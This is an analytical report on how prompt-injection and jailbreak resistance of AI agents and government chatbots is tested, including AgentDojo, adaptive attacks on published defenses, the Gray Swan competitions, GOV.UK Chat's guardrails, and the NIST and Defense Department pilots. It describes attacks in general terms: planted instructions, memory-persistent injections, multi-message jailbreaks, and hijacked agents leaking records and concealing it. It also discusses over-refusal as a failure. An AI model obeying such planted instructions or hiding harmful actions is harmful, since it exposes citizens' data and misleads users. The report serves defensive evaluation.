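In 2024, the attacks succeeded less than 25 percent of the time against the best agents, and 8 percent of the time when a detector screened the data. Those figures are now out of date, but the paper also found that more capable models were easier to attack, because weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low success rate can therefore result from an agent's incompetence rather than its defenses.

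In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined how much AgentDojo's results depended on its ready-made attacks. It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting those attacks. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

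The team had set those tasks aside, so the result can't come from an attack that works only on the examples used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, so a real attacker might not need to know much about an agency's system. CAISI tested only one model, which newer ones have long since replaced, so the 81 percent figure doesn't show how vulnerable 2026 models are. It does show that a system can score well against old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones written for it.

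An agency can run AgentDojo itself, since Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* offers a ready-to-run version and CAISI has published its extensions. But an agency that runs only the attacks included with AgentDojo will measure the equivalent of CAISI's 11 percent attack success rate.

Defenses can look strong when they are tested only with attacks that weren't adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of twelve published defenses. The reported attack success rates for most of these defenses had been near zero. An automated attacker proposed a text, scored the result, revised the text and tried again. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in an online competition. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

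Spotlighting is a defense that marks trusted text with special tokens. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it in as few as 1 percent of cases, but the adapted attack succeeded in more than 95 percent. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. PIGuard, which screens incoming text, did better than the other detectors, but the adapted attack still succeeded 71 percent of the time.

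The MELON defense runs an agent a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls as in the first run. Keeping the defense secret helped only a little. An automated attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of it and 95 percent with full knowledge. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

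Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget, and in attacks on detectors, the automated attacker had access to the detector's confidence score. Someone using a government chatbot would not see that score. The results therefore show that attackers can break these defenses, but not how often a fraudster would succeed. The tests also differed too much to rank the defenses. None of the twelve defenses works like CaMeL, which controls which data can reach which tool.

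Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. If a vendor tells an agency its guardrail stops 99 percent of attacks, the agency should ask whether the people who wrote those attacks knew about the guardrail and could revise them after each failure.

### What the public competitions measured

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. UK AISI and several AI developers, including some whose models were under attack, sponsored two of these competitions. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't easily favor or single out a company.

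*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger competition, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only planted instructions.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
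| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt (calculated) | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| What usually counted as success | The agent violated a stated policy | The agent did the harmful act and its reply hid this from the user |

The two rates are close by coincidence, since the models, tasks and definitions of success all differed. Zou and colleagues also give an overall rate of 12.7 percent for their competition, nearly four times the figure in the table. They calculate it by dividing successes by user sessions, each of which may contain several attempts. An agency comparing two vendors' success rates has to check what each vendor divided by.

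Indirect attacks, which use planted instructions, succeeded much more often than direct requests. In the 2025 competition, 27.1 percent of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7 percent of direct ones. For breaches of confidentiality, the category closest to a leaked tax record, the rates were 29.8 and 7.8 percent. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, both rates were lower but the relative gap was wider, with 3.77 percent of indirect attacks and about 0.05 percent of direct ones succeeding, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

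In one of the 2025 scenarios, an attacker got an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records. The simulated tool evidently used the service-account design, and the own-record design would have prevented the leak.

In the later competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in a separate evaluation, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models. An agency can therefore reduce its risk somewhat by choosing a more resistant model.

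These rates are too high in that the participants could read the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A fraudster who mails a letter to the IRS would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are also too low in that most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it. An agent that emails a taxpayer's file to a stranger has exposed the data even if it then admits doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16 percent of attempts, roughly twice its official success rate.

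### What repeated attempts add

The earlier calculation for a guardrail that stops 99 percent of attacks works for any success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If an attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A tax agency could easily face that many. The IRS counts roughly 1 billion fraudulent attempts each month, and if one in a million of them were aimed at an AI agent, the agent would face 1,000 a month.

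CAISI tested how repeating attacks affected their success rate for five of the attackers' goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25, while the formula would have predicted almost 100 percent. The formula also overestimates the success rates in later tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

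Two sources give enough data to check how often attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured | Source |
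|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed because it uses a success rate averaged over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose an attack works 10 percent of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average is 5 percent, so the formula predicts a 99 percent chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first scenario and never in the second, so the measured success rate will be about 50 percent.

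In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5, 0.56 percent of attack attempts succeeded when the model worked on code, and the successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios. When the model operated a computer through the screen, 0.54 percent succeeded, but all of the successes (about 15 out of 2,800 attempts) were in a single scenario out of 14. An agency that deploys one assistant for one task has, in effect, a single scenario, and it can't learn from the average whether that scenario is like the one where attacks succeeded or like the other 13.

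Attempts are also not independent, which helps the attacker, who can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance per attempt and first succeeds on attempt 500. If further attempts were independent, the next 500 would probably produce at most one more success. If the attacker instead repeats the successful attack and it works half the time, about 250 of those 500 attempts will succeed.

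That difference affects the estimate of records exposed far more than the chance of a first success does. The agency can also influence it. If staff notice the first success and block that attack within an hour, the attacker can't repeat it hundreds of times, though a reworded version may still get through.

Attacks also carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, their most resistant model, and tried them on the others. Between 44 and 81 percent worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Two agencies that deploy assistants on different models may therefore be vulnerable to the same attack. An agency that switches to a weaker model to save money should expect attacks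 written for the stronger one to work on it too.

### What developers reported in 2026

Most current figures come from the companies that sell the models. Their tests are often more demanding than any an agency could arrange, but the companies choose which ones to run and publish.

The developers' own results show rapid progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that 0.21 percent of indirect attacks on Astra succeeded in the company's internal tests, down from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for direct attacks was 0.01 percent.

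OpenAI generates these test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also trains its models against GPT-Red. A model may learn to resist that attacker's habits without becoming equally resistant to other people's. The results for the three GPT-5.6 models give some reason for concern. In OpenAI's tests, Luna was the most resistant of them and Sol the least, though the differences were small. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, the order was reversed:

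| Model | Attack success in OpenAI's indirect tests | Success within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns measure different things, so only the rankings can be compared across them. An agency that relied only on OpenAI's figures might have picked Luna as the safest of the three.

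Gray Swan's benchmark is a better basis for comparison because its attacks come from people outside the companies, but the set of attacks changes. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. Attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time in Anthropic's card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0 percent in Anthropic's card with Astra's 8.5 percent in OpenAI's would therefore be unfair. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards, while Anthropic tested Claude without its additional safeguards.

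Results for one kind of work don't carry over to another. In coding tests, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts, but the rate was 29.7 percent when the model used a web browser without safeguards. Results also change quickly from one version to the next. The browser rate was 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 3.7 percent for Opus 5, about two months later. If a vendor replaces the model behind an agency's assistant, the old test results no longer apply, even if the new model is probably better.

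The safeguards around the model made a large difference in the browser tests. Anthropic's auto mode screens incoming data for planted instructions and blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, professional red-teamers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the number of attempts was limited. Anthropic says the attackers refined their attacks against the model, but doesn't say that they also tailored them to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defenses they tested by tailoring attacks to those defenses.

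The coding figures may also overstate Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. Anthropic's automated attacker had practiced on earlier models before it tried the same scenarios on Opus 5, so its attacks may have suited the older models better. Much of the improvement is probably real, though, because Opus 5 still did far better than Opus 4.8 in the computer-use tests, where the attacker practiced directly on the test cases.

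Some models have no published prompt-injection results. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. This gap will matter more for America.gov, which uses a Gemini model, once the site's second phase begins. Even a complete system card would not show how often attacks on the site would succeed, because no developer has tested its model with the government's tools, permissions and records.

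## How the United Kingdom and Singapore test government assistants

The United Kingdom and Singapore have published accounts of how they test the assistants they build on developers' models. The British accounts follow one public chatbot from prototype to release, while Singapore's describe methods and tools that many agencies can share.

### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to release

GOV.UK Chat is an LLM assistant that answers questions using the guidance published on GOV.UK, the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built the first prototype in July 2023. The chatbot can't read anyone's records or act for them, so it can do about as much as MyCity's chatbot or America.gov. GDS still took more than two and a half years to release it to the public.

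The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) first tested GOV.UK Chat in five short phases, described in its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Only staff took part in the first three. A dozen users tried the chatbot in the fourth, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. Two public pilots followed, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). On March 26, 2026, GDS added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app without publicity, so that it could watch real use for several weeks. It announced the launch on May 14 in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

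| Stage | People | Questions | Found it useful | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Not given | Not given |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% | 64% |
| Quiet release in the app, March to May 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Not given | Not given |

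Users' opinions barely changed between 2023 and 2025, though the surveys were too small to detect a modest change. The 2023 percentages come from 157 responses. The app study analyzed only 45, so its 73 percent figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

After the 2023 pilot, GDS said only that the chatbot's answers fell short of the standard required for a site like GOV.UK. It has since reported that accuracy rose from 76 percent, its earliest benchmark, to 90 percent. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so many of the other 10 percent are incomplete rather than false. The chatbot also answers only 88 percent of the questions it should be able to answer. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79 percent of those it should be able to answer get a fully accurate reply (0.88 × 0.90).

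User satisfaction is a poor substitute for an accuracy test. GDS found in 2023 that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Someone who gets a clear, friendly but wrong answer about value-added tax may well report being satisfied.

For the web pilot, specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, scored the chatbot's answers, and GDS compared them with model answers written by its content designers, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS also uses an LLM to judge answers automatically, so it can test each change to the system without waiting for an expert.

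GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six qualities that the team measures, including accuracy, completeness and how often the chatbot answers. Each change had to improve at least one of them without making another worse. This rule guards against over-refusal like America.gov's, because refusing more questions would lower the answer rate. The team also rejects fixes aimed at particular questions, since the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and a fix for one answer about rent would not improve answers about pensions.

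### What the red teams found

In 2023, colleagues from across government tried to break the prototype. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, later wrote under the GDS post that the model had been "quite robust", though the testers had found some exploits and the team had added safeguards against them.

By July 2024, red-teamers had found problems that GDS did not think it could solve by rewriting the chatbot's instructions. GDS decided to have an LLM check each answer before the user saw it. Its *Output guardrails* (2024) records the choice between several checks, each for one kind of problem, and a single check for all of them. Separate checks would have been easier to understand and adjust, but slower and more expensive. GDS chose the single check, partly to meet the deadline for its next pilot.

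The same document focuses particularly on false alarms, which would stop people getting legitimate answers. It treats the risk that the check might miss some inappropriate messages as acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable for a chatbot that reads only public guidance, but would not be for one with access to tax accounts.

Specialists joined the testing before the web pilot. They came from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools, and from UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a blog post on jailbreaking, GDS acknowledged that its testers had got the chatbot to produce harmful output and that others might still do so. GDS told ordinary users not to worry, saying that only people who deliberately tried to get such output would see it.

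That reassurance applies to jailbreaks but not to indirect prompt injection, in which the user is often the victim. GOV.UK Chat has little exposure to planted instructions because it reads the government's own pages. If a later version reads users' letters or other websites, GDS will need to withdraw the reassurance or test whether it still applies.

In January 2025, GDS decided to release most of the chatbot's code but keep the prompts private, because jailbreak tests had shown that the prompts would give an attacker "a significant advantage", according to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Some prompts also contained inflammatory examples of what the chatbot should not write. Keeping the prompts private has little downside, but GDS shouldn't depend on it, because attackers can sometimes extract a system prompt.

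Before the app pilot, UK AISI again tested the chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks. Testers also checked this in an IT Health Check, a security test for UK government systems. Both groups found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attempt, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS's official record of October 2025.

In its public accounts of the red-teaming, GDS doesn't say how many attacks the testers tried, how long they spent or how often they succeeded. The guardrails give some idea of what worried them. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, mentions jailbreaks and attempts to expose the prompts in users' input, and personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric in the chatbot's output.

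### How the filters work

When someone submits a question, ordinary code searches it for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user why. Otherwise, an LLM checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. The model also classifies what the user wants, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, and picks from a fixed set of ways to respond.

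For a question about guidance, the software retrieves passages from roughly 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. GDS leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. The LLM writes an answer from the passages, and another LLM call checks it against a numbered list of rules. If the answer breaks a rule, the user doesn't see it.

Leaving pages out is the strongest of these measures, because the chatbot can't retrieve a page that isn't in its index. But GDS selects pages by document type, so a page of an approved type could still name someone. The two LLM checks are less dependable because each model reads text that an attacker may have influenced. They still make an attack harder, since an attacker must get a question past one check and the resulting answer past the other. The documentation describes the jailbreak check as applying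 to the user's question, so a tester should also try spreading a forbidden request over several messages that look harmless individually.

Pattern matching catches a card number but not a sentence in which a user gives their name, street and illness. GDS encrypts questions and answers and restricts access to them, but it stores them for 12 months, so sensitive details could still build up, as they could in the IRS's chat transcripts. Even in a comment on the March 2026 blog post about the pilots, a reader writing about a payment for his children included personal information that GDS staff had to remove.

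The chatbot took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in 2025, and test users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. GDS says this would require redesigning some guardrails, because the current output check runs on the complete answer before the user sees it. Any new design would need another round of test attacks, since a user might read or copy a forbidden sentence before the software could withdraw it.

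### What 508 failed jailbreaks prove

People tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat 508 times during the two public pilots, in about 2 percent of the 26,508 questions. GDS says its guardrails stopped every attempt. Participants in the Gray Swan competitions succeeded in a little over 3 percent of their attempts. At that rate, 16 or 17 of the 508 attempts would have succeeded.

The comparison is biased in GOV.UK Chat's favour, because the competitors were attacking for prize money, while many of the pilot's users were probably just curious. Even if all 508 attempts had been independent and equally skilled, their failure would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 percent, or around 60 successes in 10,000 attempts.

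The count may also be incomplete. GDS does not explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If it relied on the jailbreak check, any attack that fooled the check would be missing from both the attempts and the successes. Staff might have found such an attack by reading conversations, but in the web pilot they scored only 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, less than 5 percent of the total. GDS could measure how many attacks it misses by having colleagues add known attacks to ordinary traffic and checking how many appear in its count.

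### From answering to acting

In January 2026, the UK government announced that Anthropic, whose models already power GOV.UK Chat, would help build an assistant that does more than answer questions. It will first serve people looking for work. Anthropic says it will give personalized career advice, direct people to suitable services and remember earlier conversations. Users will be able to control what it remembers and opt out. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, the government expected a pilot later in 2026 and said that using the assistant would be optional.

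The announcements give little detail on how testing will change. Anthropic mentions a phased pilot and its continuing work with UK AISI on testing its models. Neither announcement describes tests of the agent's tools, memory or permissions. GDS may be running such tests privately, but it designed its published method for a system that only produces text.

That method isn't enough. The output guardrail, for example, checks an answer before the user sees it, but by then an agent may already have sent a form or changed a record. GDS would need to check every tool call before it runs, preferably with ordinary code that has a record of what the user has authorized. It would also need to add to the six qualities it measures, because an agent could apply for the wrong training course and still describe what it did accurately and completely.

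Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. Suppose the agent reads a job advert containing a planted instruction to recommend one recruiter, and saves that instruction as the user's preference. The user might get biased advice weeks later, when the advert is no longer online. A tester would have to plant the instruction in one session and look for its effects in another. The tester should also delete a memory through the user's settings and check that the agent can no longer use it.

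The government would also have to decide how independent the testers should be. GDS and UK AISI both belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which selected Anthropic to help build the agent. Sharing a department makes it easier to give testers access to prompts and code. But the department has promoted the project, so outsiders would have more reason to trust a good result if UK AISI published what it attacked and how often it succeeded.

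### Singapore's shared methods and tools

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds software for use across the government. Its researchers have published a framework for testing the safety of complete LLM applications. They argue that testing the underlying model is not enough, because the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the guardrails all affect what the application does.

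Under the framework, an organization first adapts a taxonomy of risks to its own setting. A chatbot that helps teachers plan lessons and one that explains pension rules can fail in different ways, so a standard list would miss some failures and waste effort on others. Testers then send prompts for each risk to the application and score its replies. GovTech automates much of this work and offers testing and guardrails to government teams as shared services, so a small agency can test a chatbot without first hiring its own red team.

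GovTech also built LionGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and trained it for Singlish, the local form of English, which borrows from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. In GovTech's own evaluation, LionGuard recognized unsafe Singlish better than widely used moderation services did. A later version also covers Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. This wider coverage helps against jailbreaks in less common languages, which are also a reason for British testers to try Welsh.

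A classifier such as LionGuard checks whether a reply is hateful, sexual or violent, among other things. It would have let through MyCity's unlawful advice that landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers, because the advice was politely worded. An agency that uses LionGuard still needs experts to check the facts.

Singapore's guidance for organizations outside government comes mainly from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the media and telecoms industries, and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing. A draft starter kit for testing LLM applications covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. In a separate assurance pilot, the foundation paired organizations that were already using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

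One lesson of that pilot was to test the steps inside an application as well as its final output. This is especially useful when the application handles personal data. An assistant might retrieve a stranger's file and then leave it out of its reply. A tester who read only the reply would find nothing wrong, although a slightly different question might have led the assistant to reveal the file.

### How the two approaches compare

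| | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | One product, which GDS released in stages | Shared methods and services for many agencies |
| Attacks | Mainly human red teams, with automated evaluation and monitoring | Mainly automated sets of prompts |
| What testers attack | The complete application | The complete application |
| What the government publishes | Pilot figures, design decisions and most of the code, but not the prompts or the red teams' success rates | The testing framework, LionGuard and guidance for other organizations |

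Britain's staged release suits a chatbot with a national audience and a permanent team. A town council with one web developer could not sustain more than two years of pilots, and would benefit more from a central testing service like GovTech's. Central testing also lets one team notice when the same attack works on several agencies' chatbots.

Automated sets go out of date, as CAISI found with AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, so a chatbot that passes the same prompts every month may still be vulnerable to new ones. Human testers can invent new attacks, as they do in exercises that NIST and the US Defense Department have run, but hiring them again after every small change would cost too much. An agency could run the automated set on each new version, hire testers before a major release, and add the attacks they discover to the set.

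Britain tested an application that held no private records, and neither country appears to have published a figure for how often attackers can make a government assistant open another citizen's file. LionGuard and GDS's output check wouldn't provide that figure, because both examine the text of a reply, not who is entitled to read it.

Pilots also carry a different risk when they use real records. When GOV.UK Chat gave a pilot user an incomplete answer about childcare, GDS could improve the retrieval and the user could check the linked page. If an assistant shows one person's tax return to another, GDS can fix the software but can't undo the disclosure.

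## United States exercises with human testers: the Defense Department and NIST

In fall 2024 the US Defense Department had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts test LLMs on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. It told the testers to use fictional patients, so the exercise put no one's records at risk. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sponsored the pilot, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that specializes in AI evaluation, conducted it with the Defense Health Agency.

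The testers were volunteers from the military's health system, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025). They were instructed to imitate real work, such as summarizing a patient's record or asking for clinical advice. They compared three popular models, whose names the organizers masked to prevent bias. Masking the names was sensible during the test, since a clinician who likes one company's products might judge them more kindly. But the department still didn't name the models when DefenseScoop asked afterwards, so a hospital can't use the results to choose between them.

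On January 2, 2025, the department announced "over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases". A spokesperson said some involved demographic bias, but gave no examples. A clinician can look for such bias by writing two notes that differ only in the patient's sex or race and comparing the summaries.

### Why 800 findings are not a failure rate

The department's public statements don't explain what counted as a finding. If two clinicians noticed that a model had left out the same allergy, that may have counted as one finding or two. A clumsy sentence may also have counted the same as a fatal dosing error. The word "potential" suggests that not every finding had been confirmed, but news coverage soon omitted it. MeriTalk, for example, reported that the pilot had identified "more than 800 vulnerabilities".

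Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts, which the department didn't give. If each finding came from a separate conversation, 800 findings from 200 testers would mean a failure rate of 40 percent if each tester held 10 conversations, but 4 percent if each held 100. Either rate would also combine three models and two jobs, and one model might have accounted for most of the findings.

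The pilot's findings are more useful as a source of new tests, and the department planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors. If a summary left out a patient's blood thinner, for example, testers could give the same note to each new model 50 times and count the omissions to estimate how often it makes that mistake. The estimate could become misleading once vendors began training their models on the benchmark.

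### How NIST's pilot worked

NIST's ARIA pilot recorded more about each conversation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications. Testers used the applications in three harmless scenarios, each a stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What red-teamers tried to get | What it stood in for |
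|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | The ending of a series, or a refusal to give harmless information about it | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | A recipe that breaks the user's dietary rules | Risks of personalization, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Confident but false travel advice, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu | False information stated as fact |

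NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a script of fixed prompts, one of which asked for Fourth of July hamburgers, "the more raw, the better". In red-teaming, people tried to break the guardrails. In field testing, people used the applications as they might at home. They first chatted about any topic they liked, then looked up a series or planned a meal or trip. Afterwards they answered questions about the application, including whether they would cook the meal it had recommended.

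NIST counted a guardrail as violated if the application either released forbidden content or withheld permitted content. This definition covers over-refusal of the kind seen on America.gov. A chatbot that refused every question about a series would violate the guardrail even though it revealed no spoilers.

The TV scenario tests guardrails well but is a poor substitute for testing data access. A general-purpose model probably learned the endings of famous series in training, so only its refusal training, instructions and filters stop it from revealing them. A taxpayer's balance isn't in the model, so keeping it safe depends mainly on the permissions of the tool that fetches it.

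### What each level found

Seven annotators judged 508 conversations from the pilot, answering set questions such as whether the information was out of date. NIST converted their judgments and the testers' answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the scores fit together, using one application from each scenario and responses from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers.

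For the travel planner's red-teaming, the annotators' judgments averaged 3.52 and the red-teamers' own answers averaged 2.24, so the score for that level was the mean of the two, 2.88. The overall score is the highest (worst) of the three levels' scores, so that good results on scripted prompts don't hide bad results with people.

| Level | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
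| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application scored highest at a different testing level. The scripted prompts turned up no outdated information from the travel planner (a score of 0), but annotators found some when people used the planner, and scored the problem 3.18 in red-teaming and 2.81 in field testing.

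The meal planner did worst on scripted prompts and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the application may have struggled with isolated prompts, or that the prompts may have been unlike real use. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. An agency would need to find out which explanation was right, because unrealistic prompts are easy to replace, but users who can't see mistakes will act on them.

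Results from the TV application give some reason to think that users miss problems. Its field testers strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, while annotators scored the same level of testing 3.26 for guardrail violations. Some of those violations may have been refusals, which the spoiler question didn't cover. But someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognize a spoiler, just as a taxpayer may not know that a deduction doesn't exist.

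The scores depend too much on how NIST combined them to support much more than this. Field testers rated the TV application at 5, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. NIST used the median of their five scores, which was also 5. With the mean, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46, and red-teaming, at 3.55, would have become the worst level.

Greenberg and colleagues also list superfluous content among the problems that recurred across applications. However, the annotators' scores for it were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications in field testing, and 4.69 for all three in red-teaming. Different applications are unlikely to be so similar, and two annotators made only 65 judgments in that whole category, so the scores may reflect the method of calculation more than the applications. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot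 to rank models, because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty.

Even the yes-or-no question of whether an application had violated a guardrail gave unstable results. In the judgments that NIST labels "non-calibrated", annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, a violation rate of 29 percent, excluding 111 cases where they couldn't tell. The calibrated judgments contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a rate of 18 percent. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole gap. Both also appear to mix attacks with ordinary use, so neither percentage is an attack success rate.

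NIST asked its red-teamers how many attacks they had tried in each scenario and how many had worked, which would allow it to estimate a success rate. It also asked how much effort the attacks had needed. The answers are self-reported, and NIST asked separately whether it had been obvious when an attack succeeded. The Defense Department could have used the same three questions to compare its 800 findings with the number of attacks tried and the effort involved.

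### What experts, users and security specialists notice

The Defense Department called its pilot red-teaming, but asking clinicians to imitate their daily work is closer to what NIST calls field testing. Clinicians are well suited to this. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can still read well, so a security specialist without medical training may not notice the omission. But a doctor has no particular reason to check where the chat window sends its data, a check that could have caught EchoLeak.

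Suppose a tax assistant tells a widow that she owes a penalty, and its reply loads an image from an unfamiliar domain. A tax preparer might see that the penalty doesn't apply to her. The widow might miss that, but she would know that she didn't understand what to do next. A security specialist would notice the image. An agency that hired only security specialists as testers might block the domain but keep demanding the penalty.

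Ordinary users are also the best source of questions that the designers didn't expect. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". Security specialists are better at turning an odd reply into an attack, as Noma did when Agentforce answered questions unrelated to its task.

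A public contest can help an agency find such specialists. Humane Intelligence ran an online qualifying round with NIST in late 2024, open to any US resident aged 18 or over, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). One participant wrote in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that more than 500 people took part and that the top 30 scorers were invited to a second round at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. There they worked together to attack four systems, including a video avatar generator and a chatbot that used retrieval.

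About 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break the systems in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. They averaged about three and a half each, compared with about four findings per person in the medical pilot. The similarity means very little because one group was attacking systems and the other was mostly doing simulated medical work, which is another reason not to compare exercises by their totals.

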